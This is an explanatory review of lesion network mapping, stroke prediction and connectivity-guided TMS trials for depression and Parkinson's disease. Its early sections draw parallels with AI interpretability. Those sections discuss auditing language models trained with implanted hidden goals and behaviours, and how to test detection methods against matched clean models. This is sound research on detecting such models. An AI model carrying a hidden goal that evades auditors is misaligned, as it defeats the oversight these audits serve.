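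Testing the probe on new statements exposes this kind of memorising, because past coin tosses don't predict new ones. It won't expose a probe that has learned a consistent but irrelevant rule. John Hewitt and Percy Liang addressed this problem in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), which studied probes that read parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from ELMo, an early language model. As a control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. The tags have no grammatical meaning, so a probe can predict them only by memorising which word has which tag. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

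On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe and a slightly more complex one both identified parts of speech with about 97% accuracy. On the random tags, the linear probe scored about 71% and the more complex one about 93%. Because the more complex probe learned random tags almost as well as real ones, its 97% was weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Probes were also slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second, but clearly more selective on the second, so it is less clear which layer represents parts of speech better.

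Someone testing a probe for dishonesty could label the same statements by an arbitrary but consistent rule, such as whether they mention a person, and train the same kind of probe on those labels. If it did equally well, the dishonesty probe's high accuracy would show only that such probes can read many properties from the activations, of which dishonesty is one. That would weaken the claim that the model has a distinct internal representation of its own dishonesty, though the probe could still be useful for detecting it.

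### Autoencoders on networks that have learned nothing

Sparse autoencoders learn without labels, so the natural control is to change the model instead of the labels. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), Thomas Heap and colleagues replaced the trained weights of Pythia models, a family of open language models, with random numbers and trained autoencoders on the activations. They then scored the features with a standard automated procedure, which measures how well a language model can use a feature's description to predict where the feature will be active.

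In many settings, the features of a network with random weights, which has learned nothing about language, scored about as well as those of trained models. Its autoencoders also scored about as well on the usual measures of how accurately they reconstruct the activations.

One likely reason is that a random network still receives real text. Each word enters as its own list of numbers, and random layers scramble these lists without making them all the same. An untrained network can therefore have a feature that responds to the word "river", and "active on the word river" is a correct and easily tested description of it. The structure comes from the text, much as the hubs in a lesion network map come from the connectome.

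For the same reason, a network with random weights is an imperfect stand-in for one with nothing to find. If a trained and a random network score the same, the score can't distinguish what the trained network learned from what was already in its input, but the trained network's features may still be meaningful. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely comparing trained networks with random ones and measuring how abstract their features are. For example, a feature that responds to insults in several languages would be harder to explain as a response to particular words.

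As with lesions, the result depends on what the null model preserves. A researcher could randomise every weight, or keep the trained list of numbers for each word and randomise only the layers above. If a feature still appears after the second kind of randomisation, the later layers did not need to learn it. An auditor looking for a hidden goal might need an even stricter comparison, with the same model before the training that could have introduced the goal. That earlier version already represents language and concepts such as deception, so only features that differ between the two versions could be evidence of the goal.

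### The dead salmon

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, by Maxime Méloux and colleagues, takes its title from a 2009 demonstration. Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found voxels that seemed to respond. They had deliberately tested thousands of voxels without correcting for the number of tests. At a threshold of one in 1,000, testing 8,000 independent voxels produces eight false alarms on average. When they applied a proper correction, the apparent response disappeared.

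Méloux and colleagues argue that interpretability has many false positives like the dead salmon result, since several of its methods can produce plausible explanations of random networks. They include causal analyses among these methods, so researchers who intervene on a network still need a null model. They propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate with a stated uncertainty, and testing it against specific alternative accounts of what the network computes.

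Some of the best experiments on language models already include a similar comparison. Elazar and colleagues deleted random directions as well as meaningful ones, and Aswal and colleagues looked for their search pattern in a model that lacked the mechanism for it. In both cases the comparison changed what the main result meant.

The salmon is a slightly misleading analogy for the problem with lesion maps, because its false positives came from noise, which a stricter threshold removes. Hubs come from real and highly repeatable correlations, so larger samples and stricter thresholds make them more prominent. The same is probably true of autoencoder features that reflect the text. Correcting for the number of tests would not have exposed the hubs or these features. Only a comparison without the condition, for the hubs, or without the training, for the features, could have done so.

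### What would settle the question

The fairest test of lesion network mapping is prediction in new patients. Two groups who disagree could fix the maps for several conditions in advance, then receive new patients' lesions without their diagnoses. If a map is specific, a lesion's connection to the depression map should predict depression better than its connection to the map for epilepsy or migraine does. It should also predict better than the lesion's location and size alone, since otherwise the connectome adds nothing. Boes told The Transmitter that his laboratory often finds that the connectome does improve prediction, but a 2020 study of stroke patients found that the method could not predict their deficits. Much of the lesion data is already public, so the two sides would mainly need to agree on the rules.

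Passing this test would show that a map is specific to a condition, but not that its central region causes the symptom. Tsukazaki, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *From Lesion Network Mapping in Humans to Causal Circuit Validation in Animals*, add that such a map can't show whether clinicians should excite or inhibit the target. They propose finding the equivalent circuit in animals, changing particular regions, cell types and pathways within it, and recording both behaviour and activity across the whole brain before trying the target in patients. That would be a strong test for movement or memory, where animals have comparable functions, but a weaker one for psychosis or a disturbed sense of agency. Fox told The Transmitter that the most important test is whether a map helps patients. But even a successful trial wouldn't show that the map is specific to one condition if the same target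 helped in several.

AI researchers can run a cleaner test because they can create the condition they want to detect. They can train one copy of a model to have a hidden goal and another copy on similar data without it, then give both to an auditor who doesn't know which is which. Sheshadri and colleagues' 56 models with implanted behaviours provide the first kind of model. It is just as important to include matching models without those behaviours, to measure how often a method finds a hidden goal that isn't there.

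Suppose one model in ten has a hidden goal, and two methods each flag 90% of those models. The first method also flags 60% of the models without a hidden goal, so a flag from it raises the probability of a hidden goal only from 10% to 14%. The second flags 10% of the models without one, so a flag from it raises the probability to 50%. An evaluation that used only models with hidden goals would give both methods the same score.

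## Whether brain maps predict the effects of damage

A brain map may be specific to a condition and still not help much in predicting which abilities a particular patient will lose. Researchers can check this in stroke patients, because a scan can outline the damaged part of the brain and doctors can measure what the patient can no longer do.

There are good reasons to expect connectivity to help predict the effects of damage. As *The return of the lesion for localization and therapy* points out, people can develop amnesia after damage outside the hippocampus, and involuntary jerking on one side of the body after damage outside the subthalamic nucleus. If such lesions disrupt a shared circuit, as supporters of lesion network mapping argue, a map of that circuit should predict the deficits better than the lesion's location alone.

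### Predicting a patient the model has not seen

To test this, researchers set one patient aside, fit a statistical model to all the others, and use it to predict the missing patient's score on, say, a language test. They do this for every patient in turn and compare the predictions with the real scores:

R² = 1 − Σ(Y − Y′)² / Σ(Y − Ȳ)²

Here Y is a patient's real score, Y′ is the predicted score and Ȳ is the patients' average score. A perfect model has an R² of 1, and one that does no better than guessing the average has an R² of 0. Researchers say that a model with an R² of 0.43 explains 43% of the variance. Its typical error is about a quarter smaller than that of guessing the average, while a model with an R² of 0.05 has a typical error only 2.5% smaller.

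The model can predict a patient's deficits from the location of the lesion, from functional connectivity data collected in healthy people, or from functional connectivity measured in the patient after the stroke. Only the second approach tests whether recordings of intact brains can forecast the effects of damage. The stroke has already altered the connectivity measured in the patient, so using it to predict the patient's current deficits is closer to detecting the effects of damage than forecasting them.

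Much of this research draws on the same 132 people, whom researchers at Washington University in St. Louis examined about two weeks after a first stroke. Agreement between these studies is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between studies of different patients would be.

### Connectivity looked up in healthy people

In 2020, researchers at the University of Padua reported that looked-up functional connectivity predicted these patients' deficits far less well than lesion location did, even though the maps looked anatomically plausible. In letters responding in the journal *Brain*, Alexander Cohen, Michael Ferguson and Michael Fox defended lesion network mapping, while Aaron Boes, who had helped introduce the method, said that using whole lesions was a problem. A large lesion can cover several regions with different functions, and averaging their signals can blur the connections of each.

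In *A novel stroke lesion network mapping approach* (2021), Pini, Salvalaggio and colleagues in the Padua group agreed that averaging was a weakness and tried to fix it. The BOLD signal is a quarter to a half weaker in white matter than in grey matter, and fewer than a fifth of strokes damage only the cortex, so a plain average mixes good signal with poor. The team instead found the strongest shared pattern of connectivity within each lesion, kept the voxels that fitted it, and looked up only those voxels' connections. Most of the voxels they kept were in grey matter.

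The team then compared how much of the variance in patients' scores each kind of information explained:

| Deficit | Patients | Looked-up connectivity, standard method | Looked-up connectivity, improved method | Lesion location | Location and improved connectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 110 | 3% | 5% | 43% | 54% |
| Attention | 93 | 9% | 8% | 11% | 12% |
| Verbal memory | 85 | 3% | 3% | 3% | 9% |
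| Spatial memory | 85 | 6% | 9% | 10% | 11% |
| Movement, left–right | 48 | 16% | 20% | 25% | 24% |
| Movement, right–left | 54 | 10% | 8% | 31% | 29% |
| Vision, left–right | 23 | 14% | 18% | 42% | 40% |
| Vision, right–left | 29 | 39% | 55% | 59% | Overfitted |

The team split the movement and vision scores by the side of the lesion, which left small groups. Connectivity did best in one of these groups, right–left vision, but location still did slightly better there. Adding connectivity to location produced a large gain only for language, from 43% to 54%. That 11-point gain is larger than the 5% that connectivity explained alone. This can happen when one predictor cancels irrelevant variation in another, but the combined model also had 69 inputs for 110 patients, so its result may be unstable.

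The table probably understates how much lesion location can explain, because the team limited the lesion maps to the same well-connected voxels. When it instead kept the voxels that fitted the second-strongest pattern, location explained 25% of the variance in spatial memory, up from 10%, and 24% in attention, up from 11%. In the team's illustrated example, these voxels were mainly in white matter. By discarding them for their poor signal, the team may therefore have lost evidence about which connections the stroke had cut.

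In *Post-stroke outcome prediction based on lesion-derived features*, Khalilian, Godefroy and colleagues (2025) found a similar ranking in a separate group of 340 French patients. They tested movement, processing speed and executive function (planning and self-control) six months after a stroke. They simulated each stroke in the average connectivity of 403 healthy people by setting to zero every functional connection of the regions that the lesion would have cut off. This method differs from averaging the signal inside a lesion, but functional connectivity again predicted outcomes less well than lesion location did. Maps of the severed white matter did about as well as location.

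### Why a cleaner map predicted no better

Pini and colleagues improved the method by several measures. Their maps matched the standard networks of healthy people more closely, with moderate effect sizes of 0.57 in one atlas and 0.53 in another. They also found a link between verbal memory and connectivity around the hippocampus, which the old method had not found. The average strength of a patient's looked-up connectivity now correlated significantly with language and spatial memory, even after the team adjusted for lesion size.

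None of these measures requires a large difference between patients. In 110 patients, a correlation of about 0.26 passes the team's threshold for significance (P < 0.006) but explains only about 7% of the variance. A researcher can also find a significant cluster of voxels by searching the whole brain when every patient's score is already known. Correcting for the number of tests makes the cluster less likely to be a false alarm, but doesn't make the relationship strong enough to predict individual patients' scores.

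Matching a standard network is an even weaker test. A method could do very well on it by giving every patient a perfect copy of one of the standard networks, but each map would then show only which network the stroke had hit. Two patients with damage to the same network can differ greatly in how well they speak.

Looked-up maps do seem to differ little between patients. Before fitting the models, the team compressed each set of maps into the smallest number of components that preserved 95% of the variation. Among the 110 patients with language scores, the lesion maps needed 62 components and the looked-up maps only six or seven, as one would expect if every looked-up map blends rows from the same connectome. The compression may have weakened the connectivity models' predictions, though, since some useful differences could lie in the 5% of variation it removed.

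Averaging also discards the size of the lesion. If one patient has lost 100 voxels and another has lost 1,000 with the same average signal, their looked-up maps are identical, although the second patient probably has a worse deficit. Removing noisy voxels doesn't restore this information.

Pini and colleagues also suggest a biological reason. The method estimates which regions have lost a connection to the damaged tissue, but a stroke also changes how other regions interact, including regions with no direct link to the damage. Scans of healthy people don't show those changes.

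### Connectivity measured after the stroke

Models that use patients' own scans predict some deficits much better. In 2016, Joshua Siegel and others reported that connectivity measured in the Washington University patients predicted their memory deficits better than lesion location did. Lesion location was the better predictor of movement and vision deficits, and both predicted language and attention deficits well.

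Calesella, Testolin and colleagues (2021) later tried several models on the same scans in *A comparison of feature extraction methods for prediction of neuropsychological scores*. Each scan lasted 30 minutes and gave correlations for 52,326 pairs of regions. The best models explained 52% of the variance in language, 34% in verbal memory and 24% in spatial memory. In Pini and colleagues' study, looked-up connectivity explained at most 5%, 3% and 9%, respectively.

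Part of this gap may come from choosing the best of several models after seeing their results. The models explained between 10% and 34% of the variance in verbal memory, depending on how the team compressed the scans. For language, the team also ran a stricter check, choosing the model's settings without using the patient it had set aside, and the best model still explained about half the variance. The team did not run this check for memory. It also had to exclude 32 of the 132 patients because they had moved too much in the scanner or because the stroke had delayed the blood flow on which the BOLD signal depends.

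Even with these reservations, the difference in language is too large for model selection to explain. But it doesn't show that the altered connections cause the deficit. A region that has stopped working may lose its correlations with other regions, and a scan can then detect the deficit whether or not the loss of those correlations caused it.

Measuring changes over time leaves the same ambiguity. *Re-emergence of modular brain networks in stroke recovery* (Siegel, Seitzman and colleagues, 2018) studied modularity, which is high when regions are strongly connected within their own network and weakly connected to others. Modularity was low two weeks after a stroke and had partly recovered by three months and one year. Patients whose networks recovered more also tended to regain more of their language, spatial memory and attention, but there was no such relationship for movement or vision.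 Network recovery could have restored these abilities, or healing elsewhere could have caused both.

The scans may also be better at measuring a stroke's overall effect on thinking than at distinguishing one deficit from another. In 81 of the patients, *Latent dimension linking functional connectivity with post-stroke deficits across multiple domains* (2025) found a pattern of connectivity associated with deficits in several cognitive domains at once.

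In people who have had a language deficit for at least a year, scanning their own connectivity may not improve predictions based on lesion location. In *Using in vivo functional and structural connectivity to predict chronic stroke aphasia*, Zhao, Cox and colleagues (2022) predicted scores for speech sounds, word meaning, fluency and executive ability. Functional connectivity alone could predict the first three, as could structural connectivity alone. But the researchers could not use connectivity to predict the errors that remained after predicting from the lesion. The most predictive white-matter connections lay within the main lesion sites, which suggests that they carried much the same information as lesion location. However, only 39 patients had functional scans, so the study could have missed a modest benefit.

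### Maps built from other patients' damage

The most encouraging result for looked-up connectivity came in 2022 from Bowren, Bruss and colleagues, in *Post-stroke outcomes predicted from multivariate lesion-behaviour and lesion network mapping*. The team included both Boes and Maurizio Corbetta, a senior member of the Padua group that had reported the poor predictions. It tested its maps on the Washington University patients, but built them from other people:

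1. Using several hundred patients from other centres, the team mapped where damage was most strongly associated with each deficit.
2. It placed small spheres, five millimetres in radius or diameter, at the peaks of each map and looked up their connections in healthy people. Peaks in grey matter gave a functional network, and peaks in white matter gave a structural one.
3. For each Washington University patient, it added up the values of the network map inside the lesion. A larger lesion, or one in a more important part of the network, therefore usually received a higher score.
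4. It checked how well these scores accounted for the patient's abilities 12 months after the stroke.

The spheres avoid the problem of averaging over a large lesion, and the sum preserves information about size that an average discards. The scores explained the following shares of the variance:

| Ability at 12 months | Map of damage | Structural network | Functional network | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
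| Naming pictures | 34% | 31% | 40% | 46% |
| Understanding speech | 34% | 29% | 46% | 51% |
| Verbal memory | 7% | 1% | 3% | 8% |
| Arm movement | 28% | 37% | 19% | 38% |

In both language tests, the functional network explained more of the variance than the damage map it came from. Stroke size can't account for all of the predictive success, because damage maps for unrelated abilities would also give large strokes high scores, and those maps explained only about 2% to 5% of the variance on average.

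These figures aren't directly comparable with those of Pini and colleagues, because they measure how well a model fits the patients rather than how well it predicts outcomes in new ones. Bowren and colleagues fixed the maps in advance but used the same Washington University patients to weight the scores, so a model with more scores will fit better by chance. The functional network for naming had five components, which could contribute up to ten scores. In 135 patients, ten meaningless scores would explain about 7% of the variance on average, which is more than the network's lead of five percentage points.

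The result for understanding speech is stronger. Its network had only two components, so at most four scores. Four meaningless scores would explain about 3%, and the network led by more than 11 points. On a measure of fit that penalises extra scores, the map of damage still beat the functional network in all four tests. But for understanding speech, all three maps combined fit best, which is the clearest sign in this study that looked-up connectivity adds information beyond location.

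A simple test of the patient two weeks after the stroke may be more useful than any of these maps. Scores on such tests alone explained between 58% and 80% of the variance in 12-month outcomes, partly because the statistical model had used the early scores to estimate those outcomes. Adding the maps explained a further 9 percentage points of the variance for naming and 7.5 for understanding speech, but no significant amount for memory or movement.

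### Mapping before surgery

Surgeons face a similar problem when they remove a tumour near areas that a patient needs for speech or movement. An fMRI scan before the operation can show which areas become active while the patient names pictures or moves a hand, or which areas have activity that fluctuates together at rest. During the operation, the surgeon can check this map with direct electrical stimulation, and treats a site as essential if stimulating it stops the patient from speaking.

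The map's sensitivity is the share of essential sites it marks, and its specificity is the share of other sites it leaves unmarked. Suppose ten of 100 sites are essential for speech. A map with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity would mark eight of the ten essential sites and 18 of the other 90. A marked site would have a 31% chance of being essential, and an unmarked one about a 3% chance. The map would help a surgeon decide where to stimulate first, but removing every unmarked site without stimulating it would destroy two essential ones.

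Both figures also depend on how the researchers score a match. If they use a looser threshold for calling a voxel active, or count a site as marked when the nearest active voxel is a centimetre away, the marked area grows, which raises sensitivity and lowers specificity.

Maps of movement should agree with stimulation better than maps of language do. The cortex that controls a hand is compact, and stimulating it can make the hand move. Naming a picture requires a person to see it, pay attention and recall a word, so the scan marks areas that are involved in the task but not essential to it. Stimulation usually reveals a language area by interrupting speech, and the result can depend on what the patient is doing at the time.

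Resting scans don't need a task, which makes them attractive for patients who can't follow instructions. But someone still has to decide which resting network supports language in each patient, and a network can include regions that speech doesn't require.

Deficits after surgery are an incomplete test of a brain map, because surgeons avoid removing sites where stimulation interrupted speech. When they spare such a site, nobody learns whether removing it would have caused a deficit. The tissue they do remove is mostly tissue where stimulation did not interrupt speech. Patients can also recover as other areas take over, so a lasting deficit and a temporary one support different conclusions about the same site.

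### Where connectivity adds something

How well a brain map predicts the effects of damage depends on the kind of connection it shows as well as on the ability affected. Bowren and colleagues' structural network explained about twice as much of the variance in arm movement as their functional network did. They suggest this is because movement relies on a final common pathway, the corticospinal tract, which carries signals from the cortex to the spinal cord. A stroke can cut this tract at many points with similar results, so it helps to know the tract's route, which a correlation between two regions does not show. Language depends more on two-way exchanges between many regions, which functional connectivity may capture better.

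Another study of movement had a similar result. *Prediction of post-stroke motor recovery benefits from measures of sub-acute widespread network* (2023) began with a model based on age, initial impairment, lesion size and damage to the corticospinal tract, which explained 38% of the variance in recovery. Adding measures of how the lesion disrupted the brain's wiring raised this to 68%. Without the measure of tract damage, the model with wiring measures explained 46%, which was not significantly better than the model without them. The wiring measures therefore helped most when combined with a direct measure of damage to the pathway known to matter.

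Memory is harder to judge. Neither looked-up connectivity nor lesion location explained much of the variance in verbal memory in either study of the Washington University patients. Bowren and colleagues note that few of the lesions reached the regions that their map identified as important, because most of the strokes were in the territory of one artery. A map can't predict differences between patients whose lesions all miss the circuit it describes. Memory may also be harder to predict from an average brain because, as Calesella and colleagues point out, the regions involved vary more between people than those for language.

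The two language studies probably differ partly because their maps had different starting points. Pini and colleagues began with each patient's whole lesion and had to work out from about a hundred patients which connections mattered. Bowren and colleagues began with places where damage had already proved harmful in hundreds of other people. They expect connectivity to add most when those earlier lesions are few or confined to certain parts of the brain. They argue that with enough patients, and lesions in enough places, researchers should be able to find the network from the damage alone.

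## Whether connectivity-chosen targets make brain stimulation work better

If functional connectivity can guide interventions, it should also help doctors choose where to stimulate the brain. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly in depression, where one hypothesis has gone from a correlation in a few dozen patients to randomised trials.

When doctors treat depression with TMS, they usually target the left dorsolateral prefrontal cortex (DLPFC), a large area towards the front of the brain that contributes to self-control. They locate it by measuring the patient's scalp, so the pulses reach somewhat different tissue in different people. According to the hypothesis, the treatment works better at DLPFC sites that are anticorrelated with the subgenual cingulate, meaning that activity in one tends to fall when activity in the other rises. The subgenual cingulate is a deep region that researchers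 have linked to depression. TMS over the DLPFC doesn't stimulate the subgenual cingulate directly but might influence it through the connection between them.

### From 26 patients to 501

Robin Cash and colleagues studied 26 patients who had already had three weeks of treatment. Reuters Health reported that they used each patient's scans to work out a personal target and measured its distance from the site doctors had stimulated. The median distance was 30 millimetres. Patients improved more when the stimulated site was closer to their personal target (r = −0.60) and more strongly anticorrelated with the subgenual cingulate (r = −0.57). Distance from a group-average target did not predict improvement, which suggested that each patient needed their own scan. Cash called the results "very strong evidence" that connectivity determines who benefits.

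A correlation of −0.60 would explain 36% of the variance in improvement, but 26 patients are too few to measure it precisely. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.80 to −0.28.

Elbau and colleagues (2023), in *Functional Connectivity Mapping for rTMS Target Selection in Depression*, repeated the test with 295 patients from a trial in Toronto. They found a correlation in the same direction, but it explained only about 3% of the variance:

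| Patients | Predictor | Correlation with improvement |
|---|---|---|
| All 295 | Connectivity of the stimulated site | −0.16 |
| All 295 | Distance from the most anticorrelated site | −0.02 |
| 47 with an unusual breathing pattern | Connectivity of the stimulated site | −0.49 |
| The other 248 | Connectivity of the stimulated site | −0.09 |

Even the correlation of −0.16 depended on the method. It appeared when the team modelled the electric field inside each patient's head, but not when it estimated the stimulated area in the simpler way that most earlier studies had. It also disappeared if the team did not first subtract the average grey matter signal from the scans.

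The breathing pattern consists of repeated cycles of deeper and shallower breaths, which cause waves in the BOLD signal across the whole brain. Another 47 patients had equally noisy scans without this pattern, and their correlation was only −0.12, so noise alone does not explain the result. The breathing may make opposing networks easier to tell apart on a scan, or it may mark a group of patients who respond differently. But the team found this subgroup unexpectedly, and a strong correlation in 47 patients needs replication for the same reason as a strong correlation in 26 patients.

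The subgenual cingulate was one of many areas whose connectivity with the stimulated site correlated with improvement. Of 360 cortical areas, 70 showed this correlation at P < 0.05, where chance alone would produce about 18. The left subgenual area ranked fourth. Elbau and colleagues conclude that the subgenual association is part of a wider pattern involving the default mode network.

### Why the correlation shrank

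The earlier studies had a median of 25 patients, and some found strong effects while others found none. Elbau and colleagues drew 10,000 random subsets of their own patients at each of several sample sizes, and the correlations in small subsets varied widely. The standard formula also implies wide variation. If the true correlation is −0.16, 95% of studies with 25 patients will find a correlation between about −0.52 and +0.25, so the conflicting results are unsurprising.

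Chance alone is a weaker explanation for the strongest results. If the true correlation were −0.16, fewer than 1% of studies with 26 patients would find a correlation of −0.60 or stronger. Elbau and colleagues write that correlations of −0.50 were common even in subsets of 50 patients. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that only about 0.2% of random subsets of 47 patients had a correlation as strong as −0.49.

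Selective publication could explain the difference. In a study of 25 patients, a correlation has to reach about 0.40 to be statistically significant. If journals mainly published significant results, most published correlations from studies of that size would be at least two and a half times the true one. Researchers can also measure connectivity in several ways, and those who try more than one are more likely to find a strong correlation.

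The remaining correlation may reflect differences between patients' brains rather than where doctors aimed. According to the supplement by Elbau and colleagues, the Toronto doctors used one coordinate on a standard brain and converted it to each patient's anatomy, so connectivity differed mostly because the patients' brains differed. People whose whole DLPFC is strongly anticorrelated with the subgenual cingulate might respond better wherever the coil is, in which case moving the coil would not help.

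Gregory, Siddiqi and colleagues (2025), in *Proximity to an SGC-DLPFC Individualized Functional Target and outcomes*, studied 501 patients from two large trials and found that those stimulated closer to their personal target did not do better. This was true whether the team computed the target from the subgenual cingulate or from a "causal depression circuit". Two of the co-authors, Siddiqi and Michael Fox, advocate connectivity-based targets. The sample may overlap with the Toronto trial's, since Daniel Blumberger, who led that trial, is also an author of this study.

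Most of the personal targets in this study were within two centimetres of the stimulated site, which makes any effect of distance harder to detect. But if the correlation were −0.60 over the wider range in Cash's study, it would still be about −0.35 with half the spread of distances. With 501 patients, even a correlation of −0.09 would be statistically significant. The result is good evidence against a strong effect of small aiming errors, but it provides little evidence about patients whose coil is three or four centimetres from the best site.

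### Testing a treatment and testing a map

To test whether choosing the target by connectivity helps, researchers have to randomly assign patients to a target chosen that way or to one chosen differently. Correlations among past patients can't settle the question, and several well-known trials of connectivity-guided TMS did not randomize the target.

Suppose that sham treatment lowers a depression score by 5 points, through expectation and the passage of time, and that real stimulation anywhere in the DLPFC lowers it by 17. Researchers who scan every patient to find a personal target, then compare real with sham stimulation there, will find an advantage of 12 points. They would find the same advantage if they had chosen a site in the DLPFC at random. To test whether personal targets improve the treatment, they would need to compare real stimulation at those targets with real stimulation at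 another site.

*Stanford Neuromodulation Therapy (SNT)* (2022) compared real with sham stimulation. It used scans to find each patient's most anticorrelated site in the DLPFC and delivered a high dose over five days. Four weeks later, depression scores had fallen by an average of 52.5% in the 14 patients who received real stimulation and 11.1% in the 15 who received sham. The protocol combined a personal target with an unusually intensive schedule, so either or both could account for its success.

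A more recent trial in Oldenburg, Germany, has the same limitation, because it used Cash's method to find the target in both the real and sham groups. Müller, Onken and colleagues (2026), in *Connectivity-guided accelerated theta burst stimulation as augmentation for inpatient treatment-resistant depression*, treated 51 hospital patients with three sessions a day for ten weekdays. Scores on the Montgomery–Åsberg scale (MADRS), a clinician's rating of depression from 0 to 60, fell by an estimated 12.06 points with real stimulation and 4.98 with sham. The real group was more depressed at the start (28.4 points against 23.1), but adjusting for this did not remove its advantage.

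### Trials that compared targets

The largest trial of a connectivity-chosen target found no benefit. *Connectivity-guided intermittent theta burst versus repetitive transcranial magnetic stimulation for treatment-resistant depression* (2024) reports BRIGhTMIND, which randomised 255 patients at five British centres. For half of them, the researchers chose the DLPFC site that the right anterior insula seemed to influence most, inferring the direction of influence from the timing of the two signals. The other half received stimulation at the standard site. Over 26 weeks, the guided group did better by 0.31 points on the Hamilton depression scale (95% CI from 1.87 points better to 1.24 points worse). The researchers considered three points the smallest important difference, so the trial rules out an important advantage for the guided treatment as a whole.

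The result is less decisive about the map, because the guided group also received a different pattern of pulses, called theta burst. A helpful target could have made up for a worse pattern, though that seems unlikely because the Toronto trial had found theta burst no worse than the standard pattern. The control group also received more precise targeting than ordinary patients do, because the researchers used an anatomical scan to locate the standard site.

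BRIGhTMIND tested a different hypothesis from the subgenual one, but its history is similar. In a pilot study of 18 patients, the balance of influence between the insula and the DLPFC predicted who would improve. When BRIGhTMIND used that influence to choose the target in 128 patients, it gave them no detectable added benefit.

The best evidence for connectivity-chosen targets comes from a trial that Joseph Taylor and colleagues published in *JAMA Psychiatry* in June 2026. They randomised 40 patients to a target chosen from their own scan or to one found by measuring the scalp. Neither the patients nor the clinicians who rated them knew which target each patient had (Mass General Brigham, *Personalized Brain Imaging May Improve Outcomes for Treatment-Resistant Depression*). The Brain and Behavior Research Foundation (BBRF), which funded the trial, reports in *Accelerated TMS Guided by Individualized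 fMRI Connectivity Targeting Outperformed Conventional Targeting* (2026) that both groups received ten sessions a day for five days, 90,000 pulses in all, and that the team tracked the coil's position in both. Because the dose and schedule were the same, a difference in outcome can be attributed to the target or to chance.

| One month after treatment | Connectivity target | Scalp target |
|---|---|---|
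| Median fall in MADRS score | 24 points | 18 points |
| Symptoms at least halved | 80% | 60% |
| Remission | 65% | 50% |

The remission figures come from UTHealth Houston's *Personalized Brain Mapping Improves Accelerated TMS Outcomes* (2026). HealthDay's *Individualized Connectivity-Based Targeting With Accelerated TMS Effective for Depression* (2026) reports an effect size of 0.8, meaning the groups differed by 0.8 standard deviations. With 20 patients in each group, the 95% confidence interval for an effect of this size runs from about 0.2 to 1.4, so the true advantage could be small or very large.

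The difference in response rates is even less certain. Sixteen of 20 patients responded with the connectivity target and 12 of 20 with the scalp target, and the interval for the difference runs from about 8 percentage points in favour of the scalp target to 48 in favour of the connectivity target. The team estimated that doctors would need to scan five patients to gain one extra responder, but that figure is 1 divided by the difference of 0.2, so it is just as uncertain. The trial also took place at a single site, and Taylor, Siddiqi and Fox have applied for a provisional patent related to its methods.

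Taylor and colleagues targeted the DLPFC site most strongly connected to a depression circuit, rather than the site most anticorrelated with the subgenual cingulate. Siddiqi, Fox and colleagues had built that circuit from brain lesions and stimulation sites, partly using lesion network mapping, so the dispute over that method's specificity also applies to the circuit.

Gregory and colleagues had found no benefit from being closer to a personal target based on a depression circuit. But their patients were all stimulated at a standard coordinate from a group connectivity map, while Taylor's control group was stimulated at a scalp-based target. Both results could be right if most of the benefit comes from aiming at roughly the right part of the DLPFC. In that case, doctors could get most of the benefit by using a standard coordinate, without a personal functional scan. Taylor's scans were also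 much longer, at 41 minutes, so they may have located the personal targets more accurately.

Another small trial makes the subgenual hypothesis harder to interpret. Researchers treated people with depression, post-traumatic stress disorder or both, and chose sites positively correlated with the subgenual cingulate, whereas the usual rule is to choose negatively correlated ones. In the 49 patients they analysed, depression improved by 2.5 points more on a 27-point questionnaire than it did with a scalp target. Both patients and clinicians knew which site was being stimulated, so expectation may have contributed. But if opposite rules can both beat the scalp target, a benefit from either is weak evidence for the account of the circuit behind it.

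### Targets that should have different effects

Predicting that two targets will relieve different symptoms is a harder test of a map. *Distinct Symptom-Specific Treatment Targets for Circuit-Based Neuromodulation* (Siddiqi et al., 2020) compared where past patients had been stimulated with which symptoms improved. Sadness and loss of pleasure responded best to stimulation of one circuit, and anxiety and bodily symptoms to stimulation of another.

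The same group then tested this in a randomised trial, which BBRF's *In Clinical Test, TMS Targeted Comorbid Depression and Anxiety Symptoms Separately* (2026) describes. Of 36 patients with both depression and anxiety, 16 received stimulation at the depression target, in the DLPFC, and 20 at the anxiety target, nearer the midline. Anxiety fell by 58% with the anxiety target and 36% with the depression target, as expected from the map. But depression fell by about 55% with either target, so the depression target had no advantage in treating depression.

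The successful half of the prediction is impressive because both groups received real stimulation and the researchers had stated in advance which target should work better for anxiety. But it does not confirm their explanation. Baldi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Target Engagement in a Head-to-head Clinical Trial*, scanned 29 of the patients before and after treatment. Connectivity fell in both circuits, but the team found no clear difference between the targets after adjusting for patients' starting levels, and patients whose connectivity changed more did not improve more.

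Connectivity before treatment was more informative. Anxiety improved more in patients whose stimulated site was more strongly connected to the anxiety circuit (r = 0.45), while the corresponding correlation for depression was weak and not significant (r = 0.19). The anxiety result can't be credited to the anxiety circuit alone, because sites strongly connected to it were nearly always weakly connected to the depression circuit (r = −0.93). So the map may have predicted where to stimulate for anxiety without showing how the stimulation worked.

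A trial in Parkinson's disease found a clearer difference between targets. *Parkinson's disease as a somato-cognitive action network disorder* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied a network that seems to coordinate plans for whole-body movement with arousal and motivation. In people with Parkinson's disease, this network had unusually strong connections to deeper brain structures. The team randomised 36 patients to TMS over the network or over nearby motor areas that control the hand or foot. Practical Neurology's *Large Multicohort Study Repositions Parkinson Disease as a Potential Network Disorder* (2026) reports that scores for movement problems fell by 13.48 points in the network group and 6.49 points in the motor-area group (P = 0.0003).

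*The somato-cognitive action network in parkinsonian gait dysfunction and closed-loop neuromodulation* reports that both groups had personal targets and received four sessions a day for two weeks. The patients, the assessors and the coil operator did not know which target was which. The estimated difference after adjustment was 6.57 points, with a standard error of 1.63, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 3.4 to 9.8. This result is much more secure than Taylor's, although the trial was also small, took place at one centre and measured outcomes for only two weeks. According to WashU Medicine, Nico Dosenbach, one of the researchers, plans further trials with a company he co-founded.

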